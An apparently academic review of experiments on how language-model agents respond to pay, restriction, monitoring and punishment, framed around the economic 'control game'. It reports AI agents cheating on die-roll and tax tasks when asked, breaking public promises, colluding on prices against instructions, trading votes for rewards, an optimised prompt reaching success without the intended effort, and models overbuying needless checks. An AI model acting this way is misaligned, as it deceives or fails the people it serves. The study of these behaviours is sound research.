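In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight common real-effort tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from early 2026. Each model attempted each task 20 times. They used five versions of the prompt. In one they promised $0.50 for every correct answer, and in another they said there was no payment. In two more they repeated these payment terms but also told the model it was a human participant in a study. The fifth mentioned neither money nor humans.

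Average accuracy was 68.1% without pay and 68.6% with it. Among the "human participants" it was 68.6% either way. Each version produced 3,680 answers, so chance would rarely move the average by more than about two percentage points, and a larger effect of promised pay would have been visible. The models solved every addition problem but only 25% of the sudokus and 27% of the zero-counting tables, so some tasks left room for pay to improve accuracy.

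Belotti and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that models have no effort to adjust because every prompt sets off a fixed computation. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and could in principle reason for longer when the prompt promises pay. The researchers compared accuracy across the pay conditions but not the amount of reasoning. They also capped each reply at 2,048 tokens (word fragments) and counted longer replies as wrong, which limited how much extra reasoning could help on the hard tasks. Finally, all five prompts told the model to solve the tasks as accurately as possible. A model that follows this instruction is already making its full effort, so a bonus could not increase it.

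Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tried stronger wording, telling a small DeepSeek model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. The model solved 90% of the tasks with a neutral prompt and 86.7% with the incentive prompt (p = 0.62). It attempted only 60 tasks, once each per prompt, and in three of the four task types it got nearly everything right with either prompt. Only the 15 scheduling tasks left room for improvement, so the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable effect.

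Success did rise, to all 60 tasks, when Su assigned the more valuable tasks to a larger model with a longer reasoning budget and allowed a second attempt, with feedback, at any task that failed. This shows the benefit of a better worker and a second try, but provides little evidence about whether the same worker can be made to try harder. Su also reports large gains from reviews and promotions, but these come from a simulator in which the response to incentives is programmed in.

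Su argues that a promise in a prompt is an incentive only if it changes what the agent can do or what it receives. By that standard, neither experiment offered the models an incentive, because nobody paid them. But a minimum transfer does reduce the model's options if the program running the control game rejects every number below 5, whether or not points have any value to the model. So the finding that promised pay did not raise accuracy is weak evidence about how a model would respond to a restriction.

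### GPT-4 and the rule of half

Gächter and colleagues measured how much more effort people supply when the wage rises. A comparable estimate for language models is hard to find. The closest is in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (2023), where Leng and Yuan had GPT-4 play several economic games and reason step by step before each decision.

One of these was essentially a trust game in which the trustor had 10 points. Leng and Yuan gave GPT-4 the trustee's role and drew the trustor's transfers at random. GPT-4 returned about half of what it received on average, whatever the amount, up to 30 points.

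We can compare GPT-4's returns with the human wage–effort slope by measuring both in points given up. Among the human workers who did more than the minimum, an extra 100 in wages went with about 25 more points given up through effort. GPT-4 gave up 50 points for every 100 it received. The comparison is rough because the two games differ in many ways. One difference should have made the people more generous, because each point a worker gave up brought the principal five, while each point GPT-4 returned brought the other player only one.

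In a second version, the recipient could not return points to the giver, only pass some on to a third party. GPT-4 again gave away half. People in the original experiment gave slightly less to a third party than to the person who had helped them.

This result makes it doubtful that GPT-4 was reciprocating in the first version, because a player that gives away half of whatever it receives, no matter who gets it, may just be following a rule for dividing money. GPT-4 mostly cited trust, reciprocity and fairness in its written reasons. Leng and Yuan suggest that the human raters who helped train the model may have valued fairness highly.

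GPT-4 gave less often when giving cost more, even though the money was hypothetical. In another game, ten copies of the model took turns as donor and receiver, and a donor could pay between 1 and 4 Swiss francs to give the receiver 4. Donors gave more than 90% of the time when the price was 1 or 2 francs, about half the time at 3 francs, and much less often at 4. They also gave more readily to receivers who had given in earlier rounds.

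The two measures of effort can therefore produce different results. A stated cost changed the number GPT-4 chose, but stated pay did not change how well models performed real tasks. The control game uses chosen numbers, so evidence from games is more relevant to it than evidence from real-effort tasks.

### Responses to kind and unkind moves

Control aversion requires an agent to care about how the principal has treated it. Leng and Yuan tested this with games that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had designed for people. In some versions, the second player simply chooses between two ways of dividing points. In others, the first player has just turned down a fixed outcome and left that choice to the second player. Turning it down was kind if the fixed outcome would have left the second player with nothing, and unkind if it would have given the second player at least as much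 as either remaining option.

The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the option that was better for the other player. Each figure rests on 15 runs.

| GPT-4's generous option | No earlier move | After a kind move | After an unkind move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the other player 750 instead of 400, at no cost | 87% | 47% | 33% |
| Give the other player 750 instead of 400, at a cost of 25 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
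| Split 800 equally instead of keeping it all | 87% | 20% | 7% |

The 47% figure is uncertain because the paper's text gives it as about 20%. Both figures are far below the 94% of people who chose the generous option in that situation.

GPT-4 became less generous after any move by the other player, and the difference between kind and unkind moves was never more than two runs out of 15. Leng and Yuan conclude that GPT-4 punishes unkindness but seldom rewards kindness, but the results fit at least as well with the explanation that it reacts to the other player having moved, whether or not the move was kind. Leng and Yuan themselves suspect that the model had trouble working out the other player's intentions. The principal in the control game always makes a move, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, where GPT-4's choices hardly differed.

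GPT-4 also never gave up points to punish an unkind partner. In four of the games, the first player had turned down an outcome that gave both players 750 points. GPT-4 could then take 200 points and leave the other player with 800, or take between 0 and 150 and leave the other player with nothing. It took the 200 in every run. This does not rule out control aversion, though, because an agent who resents control can retaliate without losing points, by giving less and keeping more.

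The other player's group label changed these choices more than that player's behaviour did. When the prompt placed the other player in a different group, GPT-4 gave up points to punish in 47% to 67% of runs in three of the four games. Across all the games with a kind first move, it rewarded the other player in 40% of runs when they belonged to the same group, 8% when they belonged to different groups and 10% when the prompt did not mention groups. Calling the principal a colleague or a stranger might therefore change the result of an experiment more than the minimum does.

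The study also shows how poorly generosity in one game predicts generosity in another. Leng and Yuan fitted the same type of social-preference model as Bauer and colleagues, and estimated that GPT-4 put a weight of 0.37 on the other player's payoff when it was ahead and about −0.08 when it was behind. A second mover with those weights would usually defect in the prisoner's dilemma that Bauer and colleagues used, whatever the first mover had done, but the GPT-4 they tested usually cooperated. The prompts differed, and the model versions may have too. Whatever the reason, a researcher cannot use a model's generosity in a published trust game to judge how much generosity it has to lose in the control game.

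### Paying to help a partner

Economists speak of moral hazard when an agent bears the burden of an effort that others cannot see but mostly benefit from. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game around this problem. Two agents each pick from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only an agent's partner can find out which one. Each agent can spend its turn answering an easy question for a private reward, or it can give up that reward and spend points to look up its partner's unsafe option. It can then post an anonymous warning.

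To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a fixed script, so that a lookup always led to team success and the easy question never did. Team success is worth 1 point, of which the agent receives a share α. The private reward is 0.35 and the lookup costs k. The agent's own gain from the lookup is

α − 0.35 − k.

With a share α of 0.40 and a cost k of 0.10, for example, the agent loses 0.05 by helping, while its partner gains 0.60. Helping benefits the team whenever 0.35 + k is less than 1, but it benefits the agent only when α is greater than 0.35 + k.

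Each model made 3,015 such decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never paid for the lookup when doing so would lose it 0.05, and always paid when it would gain 0.05. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost the same way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions in which helping left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Both Claude models identified the more profitable option every time when Malenfant tested their understanding.

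When the loss was 0.05, Opus 4.8 accepted it in only 14.8% of decisions. It must have accepted larger losses more often, so it was not simply weighing its loss against its partner's gain. Some of the reasons the models wrote for accepting the loss were about keeping the partner from an unsafe choice, and Malenfant takes this as a sign that they put safety first. That is plausible, because the prompt describes a hazard and developers train models to prevent harm. The same models might give up less in other games where the partner would merely earn more points.

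Their generosity also depended on the partner. When models played the full game with each other, Fable 5 looked up the danger only 55.6% of the time when looking was free, and 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been the more selfish model when playing with a scripted partner, looked it up 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15, and its rate fell to 4.4% only when the cost reached 0.40. One difference between the versions is that a lookup guaranteed success with the scripted partner, but in the full game the partner also had to do its part.

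In the scripted version, Fable 5's lookups are voluntary effort, like an unrestricted agent's transfer in the control game, because the agent gives something up to benefit someone else and nobody enforces it. A restriction could crowd out this effort. GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no effort beyond what served its own interest, so a principal who restricted it would have had little voluntary effort to lose. Malenfant did not add a principal who could restrict or monitor the agents.

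A further experiment shows why a principal cannot judge effort from results alone. Malenfant used an automatic procedure that rewarded good outcomes to rewrite the prompt of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but lookups, the effort that was supposed to produce that success, fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompt worked because the unsafe option in the game always had the highest visible value. When Malenfant broke this link, success dropped to 12.5%, and when the least valuable option became the unsafe one, it dropped to zero.

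### An agent with two principals

The agent in the control game deals with one principal, but a deployed model often serves several parties at once, such as the company that set it up and the customer using it. In *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) tested what happens when these parties' wishes conflict. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act in the best interests of an online shopper who strongly preferred an electric car. The same prompt said the model also represented Shell Oil, was deeply committed to the company's profits and believed in fossil fuels. The shop offered a Tesla and a petrol-driven Porsche.

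The researchers also varied who would see the model's explanation: the customer, Shell, both or neither. They ran each combination 30 times at each of two randomness settings. GPT-4 bought the Porsche every time, except in one combination, where it did so in 77% of runs. GPT-3.5 almost always bought the Tesla when Shell would not see the explanation. When Shell would see it, GPT-3.5 bought the Porsche in 62% to 77% of the usable replies.

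This is a simple form of monitoring, and GPT-3.5 served Shell better when Shell was watching. Dickinson and Villeval found the same disciplining effect in most of their human subjects. GPT-3.5 showed no sign of crowding out, but there was little goodwill to crowd out, because it hardly ever chose the Porsche when unobserved. GPT-4 served Shell nearly as well without monitoring as with it, which left almost no room for improvement.

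The prompt devoted several sentences to Shell's views and only one to the customer's interests, because Phelps and Ranson wanted the company's values to stand in for those a developer trains into a model. GPT-4 may have chosen the Porsche mainly because the instruction about Shell's views was longer and more emphatic. In a control case, the company was OpenAI, whose guidelines agreed with the models' own training. Both models refused the customer's first choice, a Nazi propaganda film, in every usable reply and rented a romantic comedy instead.

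### Obedience as a rival to control aversion

Developers train assistants to do what people ask, and this could determine how a model responds to control. The clearest comparison with people comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). The human principals in this study earned more when an agent reported higher die rolls, so they profited if the agent lied. In one experiment, 390 principals wrote instructions in their own words for a human agent and for a machine. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 people, whom they paid for complying, and to GPT-4. They later added GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

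Nearly all human and machine agents complied when the principal asked for honesty. But in this die-roll experiment and a similar one on tax evasion, people complied with only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task, where cheating took money from the Red Cross.

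In the die-roll task, the principals had not asked the machines to cheat more than the human agents. Köbis and colleagues also swapped the instructions, giving human agents those written for machines and machines those written for humans, and the gap in cheating remained. The gap therefore came from the agents, not from how people wrote to them.

The researchers then tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three messages. The first was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, the second said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting. They placed each message either in the standing instructions for the whole conversation or at the end of the principal's message. The prohibition at the end of the principal's message worked best across the four models. Any of the additions usually stopped GPT-4 from cheating, but the newer models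 were harder to stop.

The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and later models may refuse more often. The result still suggests an alternative to control aversion. People often refuse an order they dislike and may do less than they otherwise would for someone who gives one, but a model that has learned to comply may treat a minimum transfer as another instruction.

The behavior that obedience predicts depends on how the model interprets the instruction. For example, an agent who would freely give 40 points might then face a minimum of 5. The numbers in this table are invented.

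| How the agent takes the minimum | Left free | The principal imposes 5 | The rules impose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a sign of distrust | 40 | 15 | 35 |
| As a limit to stay within | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| As the amount the principal wants | 40 | 5 | 5 |

An obedient model shows no hidden cost of control if it takes the minimum as a limit, but if it takes the minimum as a request, it lowers the principal's payoff even more than an agent who feels distrusted does. A researcher who compared only the first two columns would mistake this for extreme control aversion, when the model was trying to do what the principal wanted. The last column distinguishes the two explanations. A model that reads the minimum as a request for 5 points responds the same way whether the principal or the rules set it, while Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave clearly more when the rules set it.

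The cheating experiments cannot show which of these readings a model would adopt, because a request to report only sixes specifies exactly what the agent should do. A minimum transfer of 5 allows anything from 5 to 120, so a model complies fully whether it transfers 5 or 40.

It also matters who gives the instruction. In the study by Köbis and colleagues, the orders came from the person whose task the model was carrying out, which is the situation developers train assistants for. The principal in the control game does not write the prompt, and a model may give her wishes less weight than the prompt writer's. If so, an obedient model would do whatever the experimenter seems to want, and the wording of the game would affect its behaviour more than the principal's decision to control it.

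## What happens when language-model agents are restricted, monitored or sanctioned

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a control game with a language model as the agent. Searches that combine language models with terms such as "control aversion", "reactance", "crowding out" and "minimum effort" return only related experiments, in which researchers remove a model's options, monitor it, punish it or pay it. These experiments don't establish whether controlling a language model has a hidden cost.

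The experiments usually measure only how much a model cooperates in total, which makes it hard to tell whether the threat of punishment reduces voluntary cooperation. In the control game, anything an agent transfers above the minimum is voluntary, so a researcher can see whether control reduces it. But a worker who contributes 15 tokens under a manager who can punish may be giving some of them out of generosity and the rest to avoid a penalty. The total can then rise even if the worker gives less out of generosity.

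### Games and tests that come close

*M3-BENCH* (2026), a collection of games for testing how models behave toward one another, includes a gift-exchange game. An employer chooses a wage from 0 to 10, a worker chooses an effort from 0 to 10, and the benchmark measures how steeply effort rises with the wage. The employer cannot rule out low efforts, such as those below 2, so this is not a control game.

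Two other studies test whether models react to having or losing a choice, which control aversion would require. People who write an essay in favor of something tend to shift their opinion toward it, especially if they believe they chose freely to write it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) tested GPT-4o for the same tendency by having it write a positive or a negative essay and varying how much choice it seemed to have over which one to write. GPT-4o showed the human pattern, and the apparent choice affected how far its attitudes moved. But the study measured stated opinions, and Buyl and colleagues found that models' statements about trust had little to do with how much they invested.

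*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports something closer to reactance, or pushing back against a loss of freedom. The prompt told each of six models to suppress its reasoning on 100 items. Claude Opus 4.7 objected but completed the task on 17 items and refused on 8. GPT-5 objected on 5 and refused on 16. The other four models never objected, and only one of them refused, on a single item. The resistance may have nothing to do with freedom, because a model trained to favor openness about its reasoning would also object. The models also had no partner, so they could not respond by giving someone less.

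### Taking options away

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) most clearly separates voluntary from forced cooperation, in a setting where agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model worked side by side for 20 rounds. The experimenters divided 100 pieces of information among them. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had what. Agents could request and send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as they liked, without penalty.

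An agent earned money only from the tasks it submitted. An agent that sent a piece to another agent kept its own copy and neither gained nor lost money. The prompt told all the agents to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue. If they did, each agent could request what it needed in one round and submit in the next, so the group would finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy finished 204.

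Yadav and colleagues then had a computer handle one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the computer answered every request truthfully, so agents could no longer withhold anything. In the other, the computer sent all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the program's 204.

| Model | Agents ask and answer | Computer answers | Computer asks |
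|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 14.4 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 89.2 | 99.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 25.6 | 86.4 |

Forced sharing raised o3's result from 17% to 95%. If the models had reacted against losing the option to withhold, they could have put less work into the requests and submissions they still controlled, but there is little sign that they did. Only Gemini-2.5-Flash completed fewer tasks, and the drop was not much larger than the margin of error on its result without forced sharing. This is weak evidence about control aversion, though, because the restriction came from the rules and bound every agent equally. Falk and Kosfeld, and later Kessler and Leider, found that people barely resent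 that kind of restriction.

The results in the last column are more puzzling. When the computer made the requests instead of the agents, o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17% and GPT-5-mini's from 39% to 19%. The drop resembles a hidden cost of control, since the experimenters took a decision away from the agents and the agents then helped each other less. Yadav and colleagues see it as proof that these models withhold information even though they can do the work.

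That explanation fits o3-mini poorly. In the ordinary version, its agents sent truthful information in answer to about 95% of requests, although this figure also counts pieces they sent without being asked, so the true rate may be lower. So o3-mini shared readily when another agent asked and much less when the computer did. One possible reason is that the computer requested every missing piece from all the agents that held it, every round, so agents received many duplicate requests and may have left them for others to answer. Five of the eight models did better under this procedure. Telling whether o3-mini was reacting to a loss of control or to the number of messages would require a version in which the computer asks only as often as the agents did.

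Yadav and colleagues also made the prompt more directive. Instead of only stating the goal, it told agents to request what they need, send when asked and submit immediately. This roughly doubled the output of the models that had trouble carrying out the work, so the more detailed orders did not provoke resistance from those models. However, in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 agents that set prices for competing firms tended to collude without any explicit agreement, even when the prompt told them not to.

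A contract can also limit what a player may do later. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared five kinds of contract in 1,440 one-shot games played by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In a hold-up problem, one side may not invest because it expects the other to renegotiate afterwards. The two models are among the newest in any experiment on this subject, but the researchers had them maximize profit. Most outcomes were identical in every game played under the same conditions. Players that behave this way have no voluntary generosity for a restriction to reduce.

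### A manager who can punish

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, put models into groups with a boss. The underlying game is a public goods game, in which members of a group decide how much to pay into a common pool. Each of five agents receives 20 tokens per round and contributes any part of them. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so an agent who contributes c earns

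20 − c + 1.6 × (all contributions) / 5.

Each token contributed returns 0.32 tokens to the contributor and to each of the other four players. The contributor loses 0.68 tokens and the others together gain 1.28, or about 1.9 tokens for every token given up. The ratio in the control game is two, so giving up the same amount helps others about equally in both games.

In most versions one agent is the manager, who sees what each worker contributed, while the workers see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from a worker, and each token spent on rewards gives a worker 3. A worker earns 20 × 0.68 = 13.6 tokens more by contributing nothing than by contributing everything, so a 5-token punishment, which takes 15 tokens from the worker, more than cancels the gain. The manager can punish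 two workers this much each round, but the tokens come out of the manager's own earnings.

Seyedin and colleagues tested six models in June 2026, all older than the best models then available. They instructed each agent to maximize its own total earnings. Most games lasted 20 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting two to five times. They first had five copies of each model play without a manager or any communication. In a later experiment, they repeated this condition and compared it with groups that could send public and private messages. The table gives the average contribution out of 20 and, in brackets, the share of decisions in which the agent contributed anything.

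| Model | No messages, first run | No messages, second run | Public and private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 (100%) | 10.0 (100%) | 19.9 (100%) |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 (99.7%) | 9.95 (99.5%) | 10.0 (100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0 (96%) | 5.6 (55.5%) | 18.5 (93%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.4 (64%) | 9.7 (97%) | 15.1 (100%) |
| Grok 3 | 1.5 (16%) | 0.4 (4.5%) | 19.0 (95%) |
| Qwen Plus | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 5.7 (62%) |

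The first two columns report the same condition, yet Gemini's average contribution in the second run was less than half its average in the first. The paper gives no estimates of variation, so this accidental comparison is the best guide to how large a difference must be to exceed the variation between runs.

Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 95% when groups could exchange messages, and to 100% when they also had a manager who could punish. The paper's best-known result, the rise from 16% to 100%, compares groups that had neither messages nor a manager with groups that had both, so the manager can account for only the last five points. Qwen cooperated in 62% of decisions with messages alone, and in 56% to 76% with a manager as well, depending on how the group chose one.

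Mixed groups of five of the six models provide a fairer test of the manager, since they could send messages both with and without one. With an elected manager, cooperation was between 99% and 100% in all six mixes. Without one, it ranged from 80.5% to 99.5%. Only the mix that left out Qwen sustained cooperation without a manager, and in the groups that included both Qwen and Grok, both drifted toward contributing nothing by the last round. A manager therefore helps keep these two models contributing, much as a minimum in the control game raises the transfers of selfish agents.

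The other part, a loss of generosity among agents who would have given anyway, cannot show up in these percentages. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so a worker who cuts its contribution from 20 tokens to 1 is still fully cooperative. The average contributions are more informative. An appendix gives them for five of the models under an elected manager, in games where the manager paid 3 tokens per round to hold the position:

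| Model | Messages, no manager | Messages and elected manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Grok 3 | 19.0 | 18.9 |

Claude had been giving nearly everything, but it gave 3.5 fewer tokens once someone could punish it, which is the pattern a hidden cost of control would produce. Its average was almost the same, at 16.2, when the manager's position cost 5 tokens instead of 3.

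Other results make this explanation unlikely. When a Grok manager was permanently in charge of four Claude workers, the workers contributed 19.9 tokens, as much as Claude groups with no manager. Under a Qwen manager with the same powers, Claude workers contributed only 10.0. Neither manager spent anything on punishment or rewards, so the difference must have another cause, such as what the managers wrote or contributed. Copies of one model also tend to agree on a number and keep to it. Two of Claude's published messages mention contributing 16 tokens, and one early agreement on 16 could explain the average for a whole game. With so few games, two or three such agreements would be enough to produce the drop.

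GPT-4o's contributions rose by almost five tokens in the same comparison. Some of the increase could be a response to the threat of punishment, which the experiment can't separate from voluntary giving, so the rise doesn't rule out control aversion.

Seyedin and colleagues tested whether paying the manager would make models compete for the position. They counted how many private messages per 100 decisions offered a deal, such as a reward in return for a vote. When the job came with 5 extra tokens per round, Claude's offers rose from 20.0 to 23.8 and Qwen's from 12.0 to 26.0. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made no offers without the extra tokens and 7.2, 4.2 and 1.4 with them, while GPT-4o made none in either case. Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace. The wages in this study went to the manager and not to the workers, so they do not test gift exchange.

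*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses a public goods game in which each agent chooses, every round, between a group whose members can punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. This design is poorly suited to detecting control aversion because an agent who dislikes being punished can join the group without sanctions. Agents who stay in the group with sanctions have agreed to them, and in Kessler and Leider's experiment people did not give less under a restriction that both players had asked for.

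### Watching the agents

Monitoring mostly made human workers try harder, and it had a similar effect on GPT-3.5 in Phelps and Ranson's shopping test. Most newer monitoring experiments have not varied whether the principal can see the agent's effort.

In Seyedin and colleagues' experiments on reduced oversight, the manager always saw every contribution, but the researchers varied how much the workers learned about the manager's punishments. In the transparent version, everyone saw who had lost tokens, how many and why. In the hidden version, only the punished worker knew this. In the anonymous version, the punished worker saw the loss but not who had caused it or why.

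Seyedin and colleagues measured how often agents broke their promises. They counted a public message as deceptive if the agent announced a contribution and then missed it by more than 5 tokens or 25%. Claude broke none of its promises under transparent punishment, 0.6% under hidden punishment and 2.0% under anonymous punishment, while Grok broke 0%, 2.6% and 4.3%. GPT-4o went from 0% to 2.4% when punishment was anonymous, and Qwen stayed at about 21%. The researchers conclude that transparency keeps most models honest. Broken promises did increase fairly consistently when punishment was less transparent, but only by a few percentage points, and repeating the same condition in this study could change cooperation by 30 or 40 points.

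The anonymous version somewhat resembles the treatment in which Falk and Kosfeld's agents faced a minimum that no principal had chosen. People were more generous when they had nobody to blame for the minimum. If models resented a punishing manager in the same way, hiding the manager's role should have made them more cooperative, but they broke slightly more promises. This is only weak evidence against resentment, because hiding the manager's role also removes the warning that a visible punishment gives other workers. A punished worker could also guess who was responsible, since only the manager could punish. Finally, broken promises measure whether models were honest about their contributions, which is different from how much they contributed.

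Yadav and colleagues instead reduced what agents could see of each other by hiding how many tasks each had completed. This made the situation seem less like a competition for some models that had cooperated poorly, but some stronger models lost useful information about the group's progress. Again, the change did not affect whether anyone could observe an agent withholding information.

### Bonuses, threats and reported motivation

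Payment can crowd out voluntary help if an agent starts to see helping as something it does for money. Yadav and colleagues gave agents a small bonus for each piece of information they truthfully sent. The bonus greatly improved the output of models that had been withholding information, even though the prompt had already told them to cooperate. These models had little voluntary sharing to lose, so they are the least likely to show crowding out. In the human experiments of Gächter and colleagues, the damage appeared after the fines and bonuses had ended. Comparing groups with and without a bonus cannot detect this later damage.

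In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for motivation more directly. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than 1,300 tasks ranging from explaining computer code to counting to a billion. Before each task, the model rated its motivation from 0 to 100. In some runs, the researchers placed one of ten short statements before the task. These included a promise of a $1,000 reward, threats of losing money and of punishment, appeals to guilt and to purpose, and a claim that the task was futile.

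None of the statements the paper discusses gives the model a choice or takes one away, although a threat of punishment is controlling in the everyday sense. The study also has no principal who benefits from the work and decides whether to apply the pressure. It therefore tests whether pressure changes how a model does its work, but not whether a model gives less to someone who restricts it.

The researchers also measured behavior. They offered models a choice between two tasks, had another language model grade the quality and apparent effort of finished answers, and measured the length of each answer. Across tasks, motivation ratings correlated with overall grades at 0.33 to 0.41. The large differences between tasks weaken this as evidence that motivation improves performance. For example, a model cannot count to a billion in a single answer, so that task will get a poor grade and may get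 a low motivation rating for the same reason, without one causing the other.

The experiments with added statements avoid this problem because they compare the same tasks with and without the statement. All the encouraging and threatening statements raised the models' motivation ratings. Models were also more likely to choose a task if it came with a promise of money or a threat of punishment. Some models showed more effort under some statements, but the quality of their answers improved less often. The threat of losing money was the most reliable way to make answers longer.

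The results therefore fit with the finding by Belotti and colleagues that promised pay did not raise accuracy. They fit less well with the conclusion Belotti and colleagues drew from it, that models have no effort to adjust. A model that writes a longer answer does more computation, and models could evidently be induced to do this without becoming more accurate.

Discouraging statements had stronger and more uniform effects than encouraging ones. When the prompt described a task as futile or meaningless, every measure fell, including effort, quality and length. Nahum and colleagues compare this to people who give up when they believe their effort is useless. But the futility statement included the words "no point in trying hard", which an obedient model could take as permission to give a short answer. A model could likewise take a low minimum in the control game as permission to give little.

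### When the model is the principal

Models increasingly direct the work of other models and of people, so it also matters how much control they choose to exert. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, measured this in 324 scenarios. In each one, a model decides three times in a row whether to let an unreliable partner work, check the work, help, or pay for a safer alternative. The prompt states all the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the cheapest choice at every step.

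In 74 of the scenarios, the model first had to decide whether to pay for a test of one of two contributors. The benefit of a test is the amount by which it lowers expected later costs:

benefit = expected later cost without the test − expected later cost with it.

A test is worthwhile only if it lowers expected later costs by more than its fee. In one scenario, testing an inexperienced member of an archive team cost 0.30 and lowered expected later costs by 0.046. Six of the seven models bought the test. In 17 scenarios, neither available test had any benefit, because no result could have improved the later decisions.

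| Model | Tests bought when none was worthwhile (of 32) | Tests skipped when one was worthwhile (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 |

Across all seven models, agents used a needless test in 108 of 224 opportunities (48%) and skipped a needed one in 21 of 294 (7%), so they erred far more often by checking too much. GPT-5.6 Sol made neither kind of error, so not all language models have this tendency. Each model saw each scenario only once, and offering a test in the prompt may itself suggest that a careful worker would use it.

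One scenario is particularly close to a principal's decision about control. The partner completes a job under a default contract, and the model then chooses the contract for the next two jobs. If the first job passed its quality check, the cheapest choice is to keep the default. If it failed, the best choice is a performance contract, which costs more but can elicit extra effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective contract, which guaranteed the result, after a failure. They responded to the evidence in the right direction but bought too much protection in both cases. Every other model except GPT-5.6 Sol also adjusted its choice to the evidence but made at least one choice that was not the cheapest.

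Sonnet also preferred explicit checks to learning about a partner by working with it. Chu and Huang built seven pairs of scenarios with the same underlying odds. In one scenario of each pair, the model could buy an audit of the partner's first job. In the other, it could get similar information by dividing the work so that the result showed who had performed well, at a slightly higher immediate cost. The information was worth its cost in all 14 scenarios. Sonnet bought all seven audits, but in the other seven scenarios it always chose the cheaper, less informative division of work.

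The partners in these scenarios follow a script, so in most of them the only downside of a test is its fee. A human partner who felt distrusted might also work less hard, which would make even fewer tests worthwhile. In one task, which Chu and Huang based on Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, the model chooses between giving the partner discretion, controlling the work in detail, mixing the two, and hiring someone else. Chu and Huang do not report results for this task separately. It could show whether a model in charge takes a partner's reaction to control into account, but not whether a model would react that way itself if it were controlled.

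The preference for protection also appears in contract choice. Malenfant describes a moral-hazard game by Kirshner and colleagues (2025) in which models acting as the principal favored enforceable incentive contracts over contracts based on trust. But a model that checks its partner too much will not necessarily punish too much. In three of the pairings in the experiment by Seyedin and colleagues, managers of another model type supervised Qwen workers who contributed nothing in 5% to 9% of their decisions. The managers could have punished them but never spent any tokens on it. Punishing cost the manager tokens and might bring a benefit only in later rounds, if at all, whereas a test in Chu and Huang's scenarios gave the model information immediately.

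## How often language models reproduce human experiments

Researchers have repeated a few hundred human experiments with language models as the subjects. The share that reproduced the human result gives a rough forecast for an experiment that nobody has run on a model, such as the control game. That share depends heavily on the kind of experiment and on what the researchers count as a success.

### What counts as a match

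The easiest test is whether an effect has the same direction in the model's answers as in people's. Many researchers also require statistical significance, which usually means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up less than 5% of the time if the treatment did nothing.

Statistical significance depends on how much the answers vary, and a model's answers to one prompt usually vary less than different people's answers. If a model in the agent's role transferred 40 points in nearly every run when free and 38 when controlled, the difference would be highly significant, but the principal would lose only 4 points out of 80.

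Effect sizes have a similar problem. To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread:

standardized effect = (mean with the treatment − mean without it) / standard deviation

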